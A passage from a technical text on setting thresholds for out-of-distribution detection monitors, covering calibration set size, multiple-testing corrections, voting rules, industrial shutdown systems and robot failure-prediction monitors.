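The last column of the table shows how to get a guarantee for the particular calibration set in use. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, argue that a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets does not apply to someone who has only one. They use the Beta distribution to find a stricter threshold that keeps the false alarm rate for that set below the target with a chosen probability. For a target of 5% and a probability of 90%, an engineer with 100 calibration samples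 can raise an alarm only when a new sample ranks among the two most extreme of the 101, so the average false alarm rate falls to 2/101, or 2.0%. With fewer than 45 calibration samples, no threshold gives this guarantee.

The stricter threshold increases misses. For the normally distributed metric with a shift of 3, lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 2% raises the miss rate from 8.8% to about 17%. With 10,000 calibration samples, the safety margin adds almost no misses.

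Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that the guarantee holds at every threshold simultaneously. If many practitioners each had a separate calibration set, the ordinary p-value would be valid on average across them, while the adjusted one would be valid at every threshold for at least a chosen share of them, such as 90%. With 1,000 samples, one of their adjustments raises an ordinary p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377. The adjustment is useful if the engineer may change the threshold later or feed the p-values into another test. For a single metric with a fixed threshold, the simpler correction is enough.

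The average guarantee is still common in robotics. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports that the false alarm rate of its plan-consistency detector did not exactly meet the limit in experiments, and attributes this to the small number of repetitions possible with limited computing resources.

With several metrics, a small calibration set can make an alarm impossible. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new value exceeds every calibration value. Suppose the engineer applies the Bonferroni correction in equal shares, so that each of K metrics triggers an alarm only if its p-value is at most α/K. An alarm is then possible only if 1/(n + 1) ≤ α/K, or

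n ≥ K/α − 1

A monitor with ten metrics needs at least 199 calibration samples for a total false alarm rate target of 5%, and at least 999 for a target of 1%. With 198 samples and the 5% target, it would never raise an alarm.

Just above the minimum number of samples, the false alarm rate falls gradually and then jumps back up as samples are added. With 199 samples, each of the ten metrics triggers an alarm only when it exceeds all its calibration values, which gives an average false alarm rate of 0.5% per metric and at most 5% in total. The same condition applies up to 398 samples, but the highest calibration value tends to rise as samples are added, so the limit on the total falls to 2.5%. At 399 samples, a metric only has to exceed its second-highest calibration value, and the limit returns to 5%. Between jumps, the quantile rule behaves like the range rule, with fewer false alarms and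 more misses as n grows.

### Why the training data give misleading thresholds

Both rules assume that a new normal input is exchangeable with the samples used to set the threshold. That assumption fails if the engineer sets the threshold on the same data used to fit the metric, because the fit adapts to those samples.

The Mahalanobis distance shows the effect clearly. Suppose an engineer estimates the mean and covariance of 50 normally distributed features from 200 samples. The average squared distance of those same samples from their own mean is always 50 × 199/200, or 49.75, whatever values they have, because the estimated covariance rescales them to an average spread of one per feature. For new samples from the same distribution, the expected value is

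50 × (199/148) × (201/200) ≈ 68

A monitor that uses the Mahalanobis distance raises more false alarms when it is fitted to too few samples. The estimated covariance is too small in some directions by chance, so new normal inputs are, on average, farther from the mean than the fitted samples are. For example, with 200 samples of Gaussian data in 50 dimensions, the average squared distance is about 50 for the fitted samples and 68 for new ones. If the engineer sets the threshold to reject 5% of the fitted samples, the monitor rejects about 54% of new normal inputs. With 2,000 samples, the two averages are 50 and 51, and the monitor rejects about 7%.

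Neural networks have the same problem. In *Outside the Box*, the CIFAR-10 networks classified 99% of their training images correctly but only 71% to 95% of the test images, depending on how many classes they had learned. A network that fits its training images this closely will tend to have higher confidence and more typical neuron values on them than on new images. The rate of 2/(n + 1) can therefore be too low for a box monitor built on training images.

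The remedy is to keep the calibration set separate. Reehorst and Schniter require it to be independent of any data used to design the score. Choosing the metrics and tuning their settings are both part of the design, so a set used for either is no longer independent. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* uses calibration runs that were collected together with the training runs but not trained on. Holding out data in this way leaves less for training, which matters most when data are scarce.

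### What counts as one sample

In these formulas, n is the number of independent samples, which can be far smaller than the number of images a camera records. Suppose a car films 20 street scenes and saves 50 frames of each. If the frames of a scene are almost identical, the range rule has 20 independent samples rather than 1,000, and a frame from a new scene falls outside the range with a probability of about 2/21, or 9.5%, instead of 0.2%.

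Frames that are only partly alike fall between these cases. For the quantile rule, a standard approximation is

effective n = total frames / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of frames per scene and ρ is the correlation, between two frames of the same scene, of whether each exceeds the threshold. The 1,000 frames are worth about 22 independent samples if ρ is 0.9 and 93 if it is 0.2. An engineer who randomly assigns frames to the training and calibration sets creates a further problem, since near-copies of the training frames end up in the calibration set. Assigning whole scenes avoids this.

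What counts as one sample also depends on what the monitor evaluates. For the robot safety filter, one sample is a whole run. The filter's score for a run is a quantile of the uncertainty over its individual steps, so a run can count as normal even if a few steps exceed the threshold. The guarantee limits the share of normal runs whose score is too high, not the share of runs with any alarm or the share of frames that trigger one. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) presents a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data. It computes one statistic for each batch of rows and compares it with the same statistic on calibration batches, so 100 calibration batches of 50 rows each give n = 100, not 5,000.

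For metrics that measure the surroundings, n can be even smaller, because many images share the same surroundings. A training set for landing aircraft might contain thousands of images but only 22 runways. For a metric that depends mainly on the runway, such as the colour of the surrounding ground, n would be about 22, and a new runway would fall outside the training range with a probability of about 2/23, or 8.7%. Adding more images of the same runways would not change this probability.

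Collecting more samples under the same conditions improves the estimate of the false alarm rate only for those conditions. If an engineer collects 10,000 daytime images in summer, they can estimate the false alarm rate precisely for summer days, but the alarm rate in winter remains unknown. Alarms on winter images are technically correct, because those images come from a different distribution, but a driver whose car stops every time it snows will consider them false.

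Henzinger and colleagues suggest choosing the remedy for a false alarm by how far the point lies outside the box. If it is just outside, the box is probably too tight and the engineer can enlarge it. A point far outside suggests that training did not cover that kind of input. Enlarging the box to include it would increase missed detections in every direction, so the engineer should collect more data from the missing conditions.

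### Separate thresholds for each class

Metric values may differ greatly between classes, even when the samples come from the same overall distribution. A single threshold with an overall false alarm rate of 5% can therefore have a much higher rate for one class. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) measured this on several image classifiers in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*. As an alternative, they gave each predicted class its own threshold, set for a false alarm rate of 5% within the class. The results below use the largest logit as the metric, and the miss rates are averages over many OOD image sets.

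| Training data | False alarms per class, one threshold | False alarms per class, separate thresholds | Misses, one threshold | Misses, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 2.5% to 8.8% | 5.0% to 5.1% | 39% | 42% |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 0% to 24.1% | 5.0% to 6.7% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0% to 16.2% | 5.0% to 6.1% | 73% | 71% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0% to 27.1% | 5.1% to 10.0% | 57% | 65% |

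The CIFAR rows are for the WideResNet networks. Separate thresholds for each class also keep the overall false alarm rate steady when the mix of classes changes. If a CIFAR-10 monitor with a single threshold received only images from the class with the highest false alarm rate, its overall rate would be 8.8%, even though all the images were familiar.

The near-perfect rates in the third column are too good to expect in use. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class. If the researchers had set each class's threshold on 1,000 separate calibration images, the false alarm rates would vary by about 0.7 points from class to class, but the published rates vary by only 0.03 points. This suggests that they set the thresholds on the same images they used to measure the false alarms.

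The difference is larger for small classes. With 50 calibration images for each of 1,000 classes, the average false alarm rate at a 5% target would be 3.9%, but about one class in 1,000 would have a rate above 17%. A rate of 17% would still be lower than that of the worst ImageNet class under a single threshold. Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly when a class has very few samples.

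Later box monitors divide the data further. For each class, *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) builds one set of boxes from the images the network correctly assigned to that class and another from the images it incorrectly assigned to it. An accurate network makes few mistakes on its training data, so the second set may be built from only a few dozen images.

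Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, keep class-specific ranges without needing a threshold for every class. Like Henzinger and colleagues, they build boxes for each cluster within a class. They then count how many values lie outside each box of the predicted class and use the smallest count as the metric, rather than raising an alarm as soon as one value leaves its range. An engineer can set one threshold on that count with calibration images from all the classes together. The small clusters still affect how tight the boxes are, but the overall false alarm rate depends on the size of the whole calibration set.

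## Keeping the overall false alarm rate fixed when metrics are added

To keep the overall false alarm rate at, say, 10% when adding metrics, an engineer has to make the individual thresholds stricter. This is a multiple-testing problem, and statisticians have several rules for it. The rules differ in how strict they are and in which relationships between the metrics they are valid for.

### Each metric as a test

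For each of its K metrics, the monitor tests the hypothesis that the new input is normal and rejects it if the metric's p-value is small enough. A single rejection raises the alarm. If the input is normal, all K hypotheses are true, and the probability of rejecting at least one of them is the monitor's overall false alarm rate, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate.

Setting each threshold separately does not control the overall false alarm rate, though people still build monitors that way. Ali (2026), in *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, checked computer-generated advice on how a person could reverse an unfavourable automated decision. The check rejects a suggestion if any of three OOD scores exceeds its own 5% threshold, and Ali notes that this gives no guarantee for the three together. On real census records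 with favourable decisions, the three scores had false alarm rates of 7.1%, 4.4% and 6.4%, so the combined rate could be anywhere from 7.1% to 17.9%.

Researchers also use multiple testing to search a batch of inputs for outliers. In *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026), each input has one p-value, and the method limits the share of false alarms among the inputs it flags. This limit suits someone sorting through recorded images, but a monitor that decides about one input at a time needs a limit on how often a normal input triggers any of its metrics.

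### Dividing the false alarm budget

The Bonferroni rule raises an alarm if the smallest of the K p-values is at most α/K, where α is the permitted overall false alarm rate. With eleven metrics and α = 10%, the threshold for each metric is 0.91%. The union bound guarantees that the overall rate stays within α however the metrics are related. If the eleven metrics are independent, the overall false alarm rate is 9.6%, close to the limit. If they are copies of one another, the rate is only 0.91%, and the monitor misses more OOD inputs than necessary.

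The budgets don't have to be equal, as long as they add up to α. In the earlier example of two independent metrics, one of which shifts by 3 standard deviations on OOD inputs, the monitor detects 85% of those inputs with equal budgets of 2.5%. If the engineer gives the first metric 4% and the second 1%, detection rises to 90% when the first metric shifts and falls to 76% when the second does. Unequal budgets make sense if the engineer has good reason to expect one kind of failure, or considers it more dangerous. The engineer should choose the budgets before looking at the calibration data, because trying several divisions and keeping the one with the fewest alarms on that data would invalidate the guarantee.

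### Counting moderately unusual metrics

Bonferroni looks only at the smallest p-value. The Simes rule sorts all of them from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍K₎, and raises an alarm if

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ iα/K for at least one i from 1 to K.

For four metrics and α = 10%, the Simes thresholds are 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 10%. Suppose the p-values are 3%, 4%, 30% and 60%. Bonferroni raises no alarm because the smallest value, 3%, is above 2.5%, but Simes raises one because the second-smallest, 4%, is below 5%. Simes also raises every alarm that Bonferroni raises, since its first threshold is also 2.5%.

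The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the same thresholds as Simes but also selects which hypotheses to reject. It finds the largest i that meets the condition and rejects the hypotheses with the i smallest p-values, so in the example it flags the first two metrics. It raises an alarm in the same cases as Simes, but the list of flagged metrics may help an engineer diagnose the cause.

If the metrics are independent, Simes has a false alarm rate of exactly α, and under certain kinds of positive dependence the rate is at most α. Under other kinds of dependence, it can exceed α. For example, with two metrics and α = 10%, Simes raises an alarm if the smaller p-value is below 5% or the larger is below 10%. Suppose that on 5% of normal inputs both p-values lie between 5% and 10%, on another 5% the first is below 5% and the second is large, and on a further 5% the reverse is true. Each metric on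 its own has the correct false alarm rate at both thresholds, but the monitor raises false alarms on 15% of normal inputs.

In the worst case, the false alarm rate is α multiplied by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. For eleven metrics the sum is 3.02, so a monitor designed for a 10% false alarm rate could have a rate of about 30%. Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction divides every threshold by this sum. The table gives the thresholds for eleven metrics and α = 10%.

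| Rule | Limit for the i-th smallest p-value | When the 10% limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.91%, smallest only | Any dependence |
| Simes, Benjamini–Hochberg | i × 0.91% | Independence, some positive dependence |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | i × 0.30% | Any dependence |

The Benjamini–Yekutieli rule can catch inputs that Bonferroni misses only if at least four metrics are unusual, because its limit rises above Bonferroni's 0.91% only from the fourth-smallest p-value onwards. For an input that disturbs a single metric, the Benjamini–Yekutieli limit is a third of Bonferroni's, so the rule misses more of these inputs. If that metric shifts by 3 standard deviations, its p-value is small enough for Bonferroni on 74% of inputs and for Benjamini–Yekutieli on 60%.

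Averages of p-values can also be valid under any dependence. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, applied them to two medical language models. Their metric is based on the share of a layer's neurons they have to switch off before the model's answer changes, and they computed it at three layers. One of their rules doubles the ordinary average of the three p-values and compares the result with α, so it raises an alarm only when all three are low. For example, p-values of 0.1%, 50% and 60% give 73%, which raises no alarm, whereas Bonferroni would easily raise one. Another rule multiplies the harmonic mean by ln K, where K is the number of p-values, but that factor is accurate only for very large K. For three p-values it is 1.1, while a guarantee requires about 2.7. In their tests, the false alarm rate stayed within the target for one model but exceeded the higher targets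 for the other. Gupta and colleagues attribute the excess to the calibration data.

### A guarantee for one calibration set

Magesh and colleagues built their OOD test on the Benjamini–Yekutieli thresholds because metrics computed from the same input can depend on each other in unknown ways. Bates and colleagues had shown that conformal p-values for separate inputs compared with one calibration set have the positive dependence that Benjamini–Hochberg needs, but their result doesn't cover several metrics of one input.

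The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute all K metrics for the new input and for every calibration sample.
2. Turn each metric of the new input into a conformal p-value, its rank among the calibration values.
3. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest.
4. Raise an alarm if, for at least one i, the i-th smallest p-value is at most αi/(C(K)K), where C(K) = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

The sum in C(K) allows for any dependence between the metrics, and the factor 1 + ε allows for sampling error in the calibration set. With ε = 1, each threshold's real false alarm rate can be up to twice its nominal rate without breaking the overall limit. If the calibration set is large enough, the resulting monitor's false alarm rate is at most α with probability 1 − δ, where the engineer chooses δ. A smaller ε gives better detection but requires more calibration samples.

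Take K = 11, α = 0.1, ε = 1 and 5,000 calibration samples. Then C(K) = 2 × 3.02 = 6.04, and the strictest threshold is

0.1 / (6.04 × 11) = 0.0015

A conformal p-value is a whole number divided by 5,001. Since 5,001 × 0.0015 is about 7.5, the largest p-value that meets the strictest threshold is 7/5,001. To meet it, the new input's metric must exceed the seventh-largest of the 5,000 calibration values. That cutoff depends on the 7 most extreme samples, so a few unusual calibration images could move it noticeably. The cutoff for the loosest threshold, which applies to the largest of the eleven p-values, depends on the 82 most extreme samples.

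With 5,000 samples, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 91%, provided the samples are independent of the network, even though the published condition isn't met. That condition requires each threshold's real false alarm rate to have a probability of at most δ/K² (here δ/121) of exceeding twice its average. For the strictest threshold this probability is about 1.4%, but δ/121 can't be more than 0.8% for any δ. Meeting the condition with δ = 10% would take about 10,600 samples. However, the condition is stricter than the proof needs. Rounding 7.5 down to 7 leaves some extra room, and the failure probabilities of all 121 combinations of metric and threshold add up to about 9%.

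With this protection, if the eleven metrics were in fact independent, the monitor would raise false alarms on only about 0.1/6.04, or 1.7%, of normal inputs, although the engineer had permitted 10%. It would therefore miss many of the OOD inputs it could have caught at a 10% false alarm rate.

### What the combined metrics detected

Magesh and colleagues tested the method on two then-standard image classifiers, ResNet34 and DenseNet, trained on either CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a set of house-number images. The Mahalanobis distances, Gram scores and energy gave a total of eleven metrics for ResNet34 and nine for DenseNet. The networks and the small images are now dated, so the comparison between rules matters more than the exact percentages.

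The published version, *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2023), compares these results with those of a Bonferroni rule. The table shows the range of detection rates over four OOD image sets for the CIFAR-10 networks, at a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Metrics and rule | ResNet34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 73.2% to 81.2% | 42.4% to 96.9% |
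| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 82.8% to 91.0% | 82.8% to 93.0% |
| Gram scores, summed over layers | 92.3% to 96.0% | 80.0% to 90.0% |
| All metrics, Bonferroni | 95.9% to 97.0% | 91.1% to 96.5% |
| All metrics, Magesh and colleagues' rule | 97.0% to 98.0% | 94.6% to 97.8% |

Combining metrics helps most in the worst case. On ResNet34, the combination caught at least 97% of every OOD set, while no single metric reached 97% on any of them. Most of the improvement comes from combining the metrics rather than from the choice of rule, since Bonferroni already achieves much of it. The two rules differ most for DenseNet on house numbers, where Bonferroni missed 8.9% and the other rule missed 5.4%.

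C(K) does not affect this comparison because it scales every threshold by the same factor, which cancels out once the rules have equal false alarm rates. An engineer who uses the guaranteed thresholds will often get fewer false alarms than permitted and a lower detection rate than the table shows.

Adding metrics sometimes reduced detection. Adding Gram scores to the CIFAR-10 DenseNet's Mahalanobis distances lowered detection of ImageNet pictures from 95.19% to 92.81%, and lowered detection on two other photograph collections by about two percentage points. The drop could be larger for networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, Gram scores alone detected 78.2% of house numbers, and adding Mahalanobis distances lowered this to 70.8%.

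Magesh and colleagues found that the measured false alarm rate stayed within the guaranteed limit for both networks and both training sets, but they describe the limit as tight for the ResNet34 trained on house numbers. That is surprising, because eleven independent metrics would produce false alarms at no more than a third of the permitted rate. A likely explanation is that the 5,000 calibration images came from the networks' own training set, which tends to make thresholds too low. The allowance for dependence between metrics may have offset this error, although it was not designed to.

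### Calibrating the combined score

The correction for dependence is unnecessary if the engineer first merges the metrics into one score and then calibrates that score on separate normal data. The calibration data already reflect how the metrics vary together, so the engineer can set the alarm threshold to use the full false alarm rate allowed.

*A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) does this for image classifiers. A layer of such a network has many channels, each responding to a different pattern in the image. The method takes the largest value in each channel and converts it into a p-value by comparing it with the values for training images of the predicted class. It combines the p-values within each layer using the Simes rule, then combines the resulting layer p-values using Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln p. It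 then compares this total with the totals for held-out images.

Haroush and colleagues chose to use Simes within layers and Fisher across layers after testing 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set. At a 5% false alarm rate, this order detected 96.4% of OOD images on average, compared with 90.1% for the reverse order, 95.3% for either rule used at both stages, and 64.7% for the best single layer. Simes works better when a few signals are strong, and Fisher when many are weak, so the result suggests that unfamiliar images disturb a few channels in each layer but have weak effects in many layers. They add that strong correlation between channels could also explain why Fisher does worse within layers.

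For these averages, they estimated the p-values from training images, which breaks the guarantee. When they used held-out images instead, detection on the 12 combinations with enough data remained at 98.1%.

Their guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. The false alarm rate can also exceed α, because a normal image that the network assigns to the wrong class may look unusual for that class. The rate can reach α × accuracy + (1 − accuracy), which is 9.75% for a 95% accurate network and α = 5%. The monitor can avoid this by raising an alarm only if the image looks unusual for every class, but it will then miss more out-of-distribution images.

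Reehorst and Schniter compared several ways of merging 24 metrics, made up of six types of measurement on four rotations of each image. Besides Bonferroni, Simes and Fisher, they tested Stouffer's method, which converts each p-value into a standard normal value z and adds these up. Their own rule is a likelihood-ratio test. It asks how much better the z values fit a model in which every metric has shifted upwards by at least 0.25 than a model in which none has. If larger z means more unusual, each metric adds

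z²/2 if z > 0.25, and 0.25z − 0.03 otherwise.

A z of 3 adds 4.5 and a z of −3 subtracts only 0.78, so a metric with a strongly negative z can't cancel one with a strongly positive z, as it can in Stouffer's sum.

The table shows average detection rates. In the last column, the networks learned nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and the remaining class served as the OOD input, which is much harder to detect.

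| Rule | CIFAR-10 normal, 5% false alarms | House numbers normal, 5% false alarms | One class left out, 25% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 79.2% | 94.9% | 73.3% |
| Simes | 80.1% | 95.2% | 74.3% |
| Fisher | 86.2% | 97.8% | 73.3% |
| Stouffer | 86.3% | 97.6% | 73.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 86.2% | 97.8% | 75.2% |

Here Bonferroni and Simes do clearly worse than the rules that pool all the evidence, at least in the first two columns. One probable reason is that the 24 metrics include four versions of each measurement, so an unfamiliar image tends to shift many of them together. With one class left out, the best rule depends on the class. Bonferroni caught more cars than Stouffer (41.5% against 33.0%) but fewer dogs (69.5% against 84.8%).

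Adding metrics did not always improve detection here either. With one class left out, the likelihood-ratio rule's detection rate was 80.3% with only the four best-performing metrics and 75.2% with all 24. Haroush and colleagues point out that a metric unaffected by OOD inputs adds noise to Fisher's sum and makes every Simes threshold stricter.

To guarantee a false alarm rate, Reehorst and Schniter apply the stricter threshold based on the Beta distribution to the merged score, using a separate validation set, so the guarantee no longer depends on the number of metrics. With 5,000 validation samples and a 10% limit on the false alarm rate that holds with 90% confidence, the average false alarm rate is about 9.5%, compared with 1.7% for Magesh and colleagues' rule with independent metrics.

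An engineer can calibrate the any-metric rule like a merged score by using the smallest p-value as the score. The engineer uses one part of the normal data to convert the metrics into p-values and another part to set the threshold for the smallest. This is usually better than Bonferroni if there is enough data for both parts. Bonferroni is still useful when there is too little data, or when the relationship between the metrics may change in operation, because its limit on the overall false alarm rate depends only on how each metric behaves by itself.

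### Why there is no matching guarantee for misses

All of these guarantees rely on samples from the distribution of normal inputs, but the miss rate depends on the distribution of OOD inputs, which could be any other distribution. If OOD inputs produce the same metric values as normal ones, in the same proportions, a monitor with a 10% false alarm rate detects 10% of them and misses 90%, and more normal data doesn't change that. If OOD inputs look more ordinary than the training data on every metric, the monitor may miss all of them.

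Magesh and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms but measure detection only in experiments. They state that no theoretical guarantee on detection is possible without prior information about the OOD inputs. Haroush and colleagues make the related point that, without access to the OOD distribution, nobody can design a test that is the most powerful against every alternative.

Training a better detector doesn't remove the problem. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) proved that in several settings no learning method can succeed, and found conditions under which learning is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) identifies possible overlap between the two distributions as a basic obstacle. If the same image could come from either, any decision about it will sometimes be wrong.

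Missed detections can be limited by making an assumption about the OOD inputs. Magesh and colleagues show that, for two normally distributed metrics, the monitor detects at least as many OOD inputs as the more strongly shifted metric would detect alone with its share of the false alarm limit. The same reasoning works for eleven metrics. If every kind of OOD input shifts at least one metric by 3 standard deviations, a Bonferroni monitor misses at most 26% of OOD inputs with a 10% false alarm limit, and at most 55% with a 1% limit. Both figures depend on the assumed shift, which normal data can't confirm.

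Engineers can replace the assumption with tests on real OOD samples for the conditions they have sampled. If a monitor catches all of 300 independently collected night scenes, its miss rate for such scenes is below 1% with 95% confidence, but its miss rate in fog could still be 90%.

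## Rules other than "any metric": agreement, voting and merged scores

An engineer can require several metrics to agree before the alarm triggers, or merge all the metrics into one score with one threshold. Requiring agreement works well when OOD inputs disturb many metrics at once, and badly when they disturb only one.

### Voting

A k-out-of-N vote raises an alarm if at least k of N metrics cross their thresholds. Setting k = 1 gives the any-metric rule, and setting k = N gives the all-metric rule, which requires every metric to cross its threshold.

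Take three independent detectors, each with a 5% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate. Under a two-out-of-three vote, a false alarm needs exactly two of them to err on a normal input, or all three:

combined false alarm rate = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

The vote misses an OOD input if all three detectors miss it, or if only one catches it:

combined miss rate = 0.2³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 10.4%

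| Alarms required | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 (any) | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| 3 of 3 (all) | 0.01% | 48.8% |

The two-out-of-three vote is the only one of the three rules with both fewer false alarms and fewer misses than a single detector. But the rules have very different false alarm rates, so the table doesn't show which is best for an engineer who can tolerate a rate of, say, 5%.

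The comparison at that rate assumes that each metric is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that OOD inputs shift its mean by 2.49. With a threshold of 1.64, this gives the 5% false alarm rate and 20% miss rate above. The next table uses thresholds that give each rule an overall false alarm rate of 5%. The last column is for OOD inputs that shift only one of the three metrics.

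| Rule | Threshold for each metric | Misses if all three shift | Misses if one shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 2.12 | 4.6% | 35% |
| 2 of 3 | 1.10 | 2.0% | 77% |
| All | 0.34 | 4.7% | 87% |

Voting does best when all three metrics respond to the same inputs. When only one responds, the vote can detect the input only if an unaffected metric also crosses its threshold by chance, so the any-metric rule is far better.

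The limits for the all-metric rule are those for the any-metric rule with false alarms and misses swapped. Regardless of how the metrics are related, the all-metric rule's false alarm rate is never above the smallest individual false alarm rate, and its miss rate is never below the largest individual miss rate.

### Shutdown systems in industry

Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear reactors have used sensor voting for decades. A shutdown system might close a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. If it closes the valve when the pressure is normal, engineers call this false alarm a spurious trip. A spurious trip stops production, and stopping and restarting a plant carries its own risks.

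Engineers write the voting rule as 1oo2 for "one out of two" or 2oo3 for "two out of three". Their calculations focus on broken sensors. A pressure sensor can lose the ability to report high pressure without anyone noticing until the next test. If such faults occur at a rate of λ per year and tests are T years apart, the probability that the sensor is broken averages about λT/2 between tests. A 1oo2 system fails only when both sensors are broken, which has an average probability of about (λT)²/3. A 2oo3 system fails when any two of its three sensors are broken. There are three such pairs, so the average probability is about (λT)².

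Suppose each sensor fails silently once in 50 years and gets a test every year. It also gives a spurious signal once in 20 years, and technicians need three days to repair it. If the sensors fail independently, the results are:

| Voting rule | Unable to respond when needed | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | Once in 20 years |
| 1oo2 | 0.013% | Once in 10 years |
| 2oo2 | 2% | Once in 24,000 years |
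| 2oo3 | 0.04% | Once in 8,000 years |

This is why 2oo3 is popular. It requires a third sensor, but it nearly eliminates spurious trips and is still 25 times less likely to fail than a single sensor. Technicians can also take one sensor out for repair while the other two keep working.

Assuming independence is too optimistic here as well, because all the sensors may share a blocked pipe, or the same technician may have calibrated them wrongly. If 5% of each sensor's faults affect all three at once, 2oo3 cannot respond about 0.09% of the time instead of 0.04%, and spurious trips occur about once in 400 years.

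The three sensors in this arrangement measure the same pressure, so if one disagrees with the other two, it is probably broken. The metrics in an OOD monitor measure different things, such as brightness and feature distance. If only the brightness metric raises an alarm, the most likely explanation may be that the image is too dark, and outvoting that metric would discard the only useful warning. Two-out-of-three voting is therefore better suited to three copies of one metric, such as the same check on three cameras with overlapping views, than to three different metrics.

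### "Either" and "both" on the same robot runs

ReAP, the robot monitor from October 2026 that pairs an image detector with an action predictor, allows a direct comparison. Liu and colleagues used 50 successful runs to set a separate threshold for each branch, with a nominal false alarm rate of 15% per branch. The thresholds varied during a run because, even in successful runs, the robot looks riskier while grasping something than while moving through empty space. The table shows which branches raised an alarm in the 150 test runs for each robot control model.

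| Branches that raised an alarm | OpenVLA, failed runs | OpenVLA, successful runs | π₀, failed runs | π₀, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |
| Predictor only | 17 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Detector only | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 | 9 | 87 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 60 | 90 |

Switching from "both" to "either" catches 21 more failures with OpenVLA (the miss rate falls from 45% to 17%) and causes 15 more false alarms (the false alarm rate rises from 8% to 28%). With π₀, it catches 13 more failures (the miss rate falls from 37% to 15%) and causes only 2 more false alarms (the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 3%).

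The failures that only one branch caught fit that branch's purpose. In some cases that only the predictor caught, the image still looked normal, but the planned action was about to go wrong. In one run, the gripper rotated too far while grasping and the detector never raised an alarm. The failures that only the detector caught included objects that had already tipped over and insertions that had visibly failed.

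For OpenVLA, the predictor alone had a false alarm rate of 17% and the detector alone 19%, both above the 15% target. Liu and colleagues say that their thresholds have no finite-sample guarantee, and 50 runs is a small calibration set. The combined rate was 28%, just below the union bound of 30% that would apply if the predictor and detector had each met the target.

These figures compare the two rules at the same thresholds, so they favour "either" on misses and "both" on false alarms. Liu and colleagues also averaged results over five threshold settings and two further control models. The "either" rule had the higher balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm) in three of the four cases. The exception was the π₀.₅ model, where "both" reached 80.2% and "either" 78.5%. "Either" also gave earlier warnings in all four cases. With OpenVLA,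 the average alarm came 53% of the way through a failed run under "both" and 33% under "either". Loosening the thresholds for "both" could recover some of the missed failures, but the comparison doesn't show how many.

### Two robot monitors with opposite rules

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, chose the all-metric rule for their monitor, FIPER, because they wanted to predict when a robot would fail its task. A robot can often cope with a scene it has never seen, so an alarm on every unfamiliar scene would cause needless stops.

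FIPER's first score measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. It uses two neural networks, one with fixed random weights and another trained to reproduce the first's outputs on observations from successful runs. Their outputs are similar for familiar observations and tend to differ for new ones. The second score measures how uncertain the robot's choice of action is. At each step the monitor samples many possible action sequences and calculates their entropy, which is low if the samples fall into a few tight groups and high if they are scattered. Variance would be misleading because it can be high even when the samples form two tight groups, as they do when the robot can pass an obstacle on either side. FIPER adds up each score over a short time window and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds.

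Römer and colleagues tested this on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope and pushing a chair. They created unfamiliar conditions by changing block sizes, moving targets or twisting the rope. The table compares the two rules for three ways of setting the thresholds. Any alarm during a successful run counts as a false alarm, even if the conditions were unfamiliar.

| Threshold | "Both": misses | "Both": false alarms | "Either": misses | "Either": false alarms |
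|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band around the average successful run | 28% | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| One constant value | 41% | 13% | 7% | 57% |
| Separate quantile for each time step | 9% | 35% | 0% | 95% |

The "both" rule looks better here even when the miss rates are similar. With a separate quantile for each time step, it misses 9% of failures and gives false alarms on 35% of successful runs. The closest "either" version misses 7% and gives false alarms on 57%.

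Part of the reason is how false alarms are defined. If the monitor raises an alarm on a twisted rope and the robot then folds it correctly, the alarm counts as false here, although elsewhere it would count as a successful OOD detection. A monitor using only the first score would often raise such alarms. The table is therefore little help in choosing a rule for a monitor meant to detect unfamiliar inputs.

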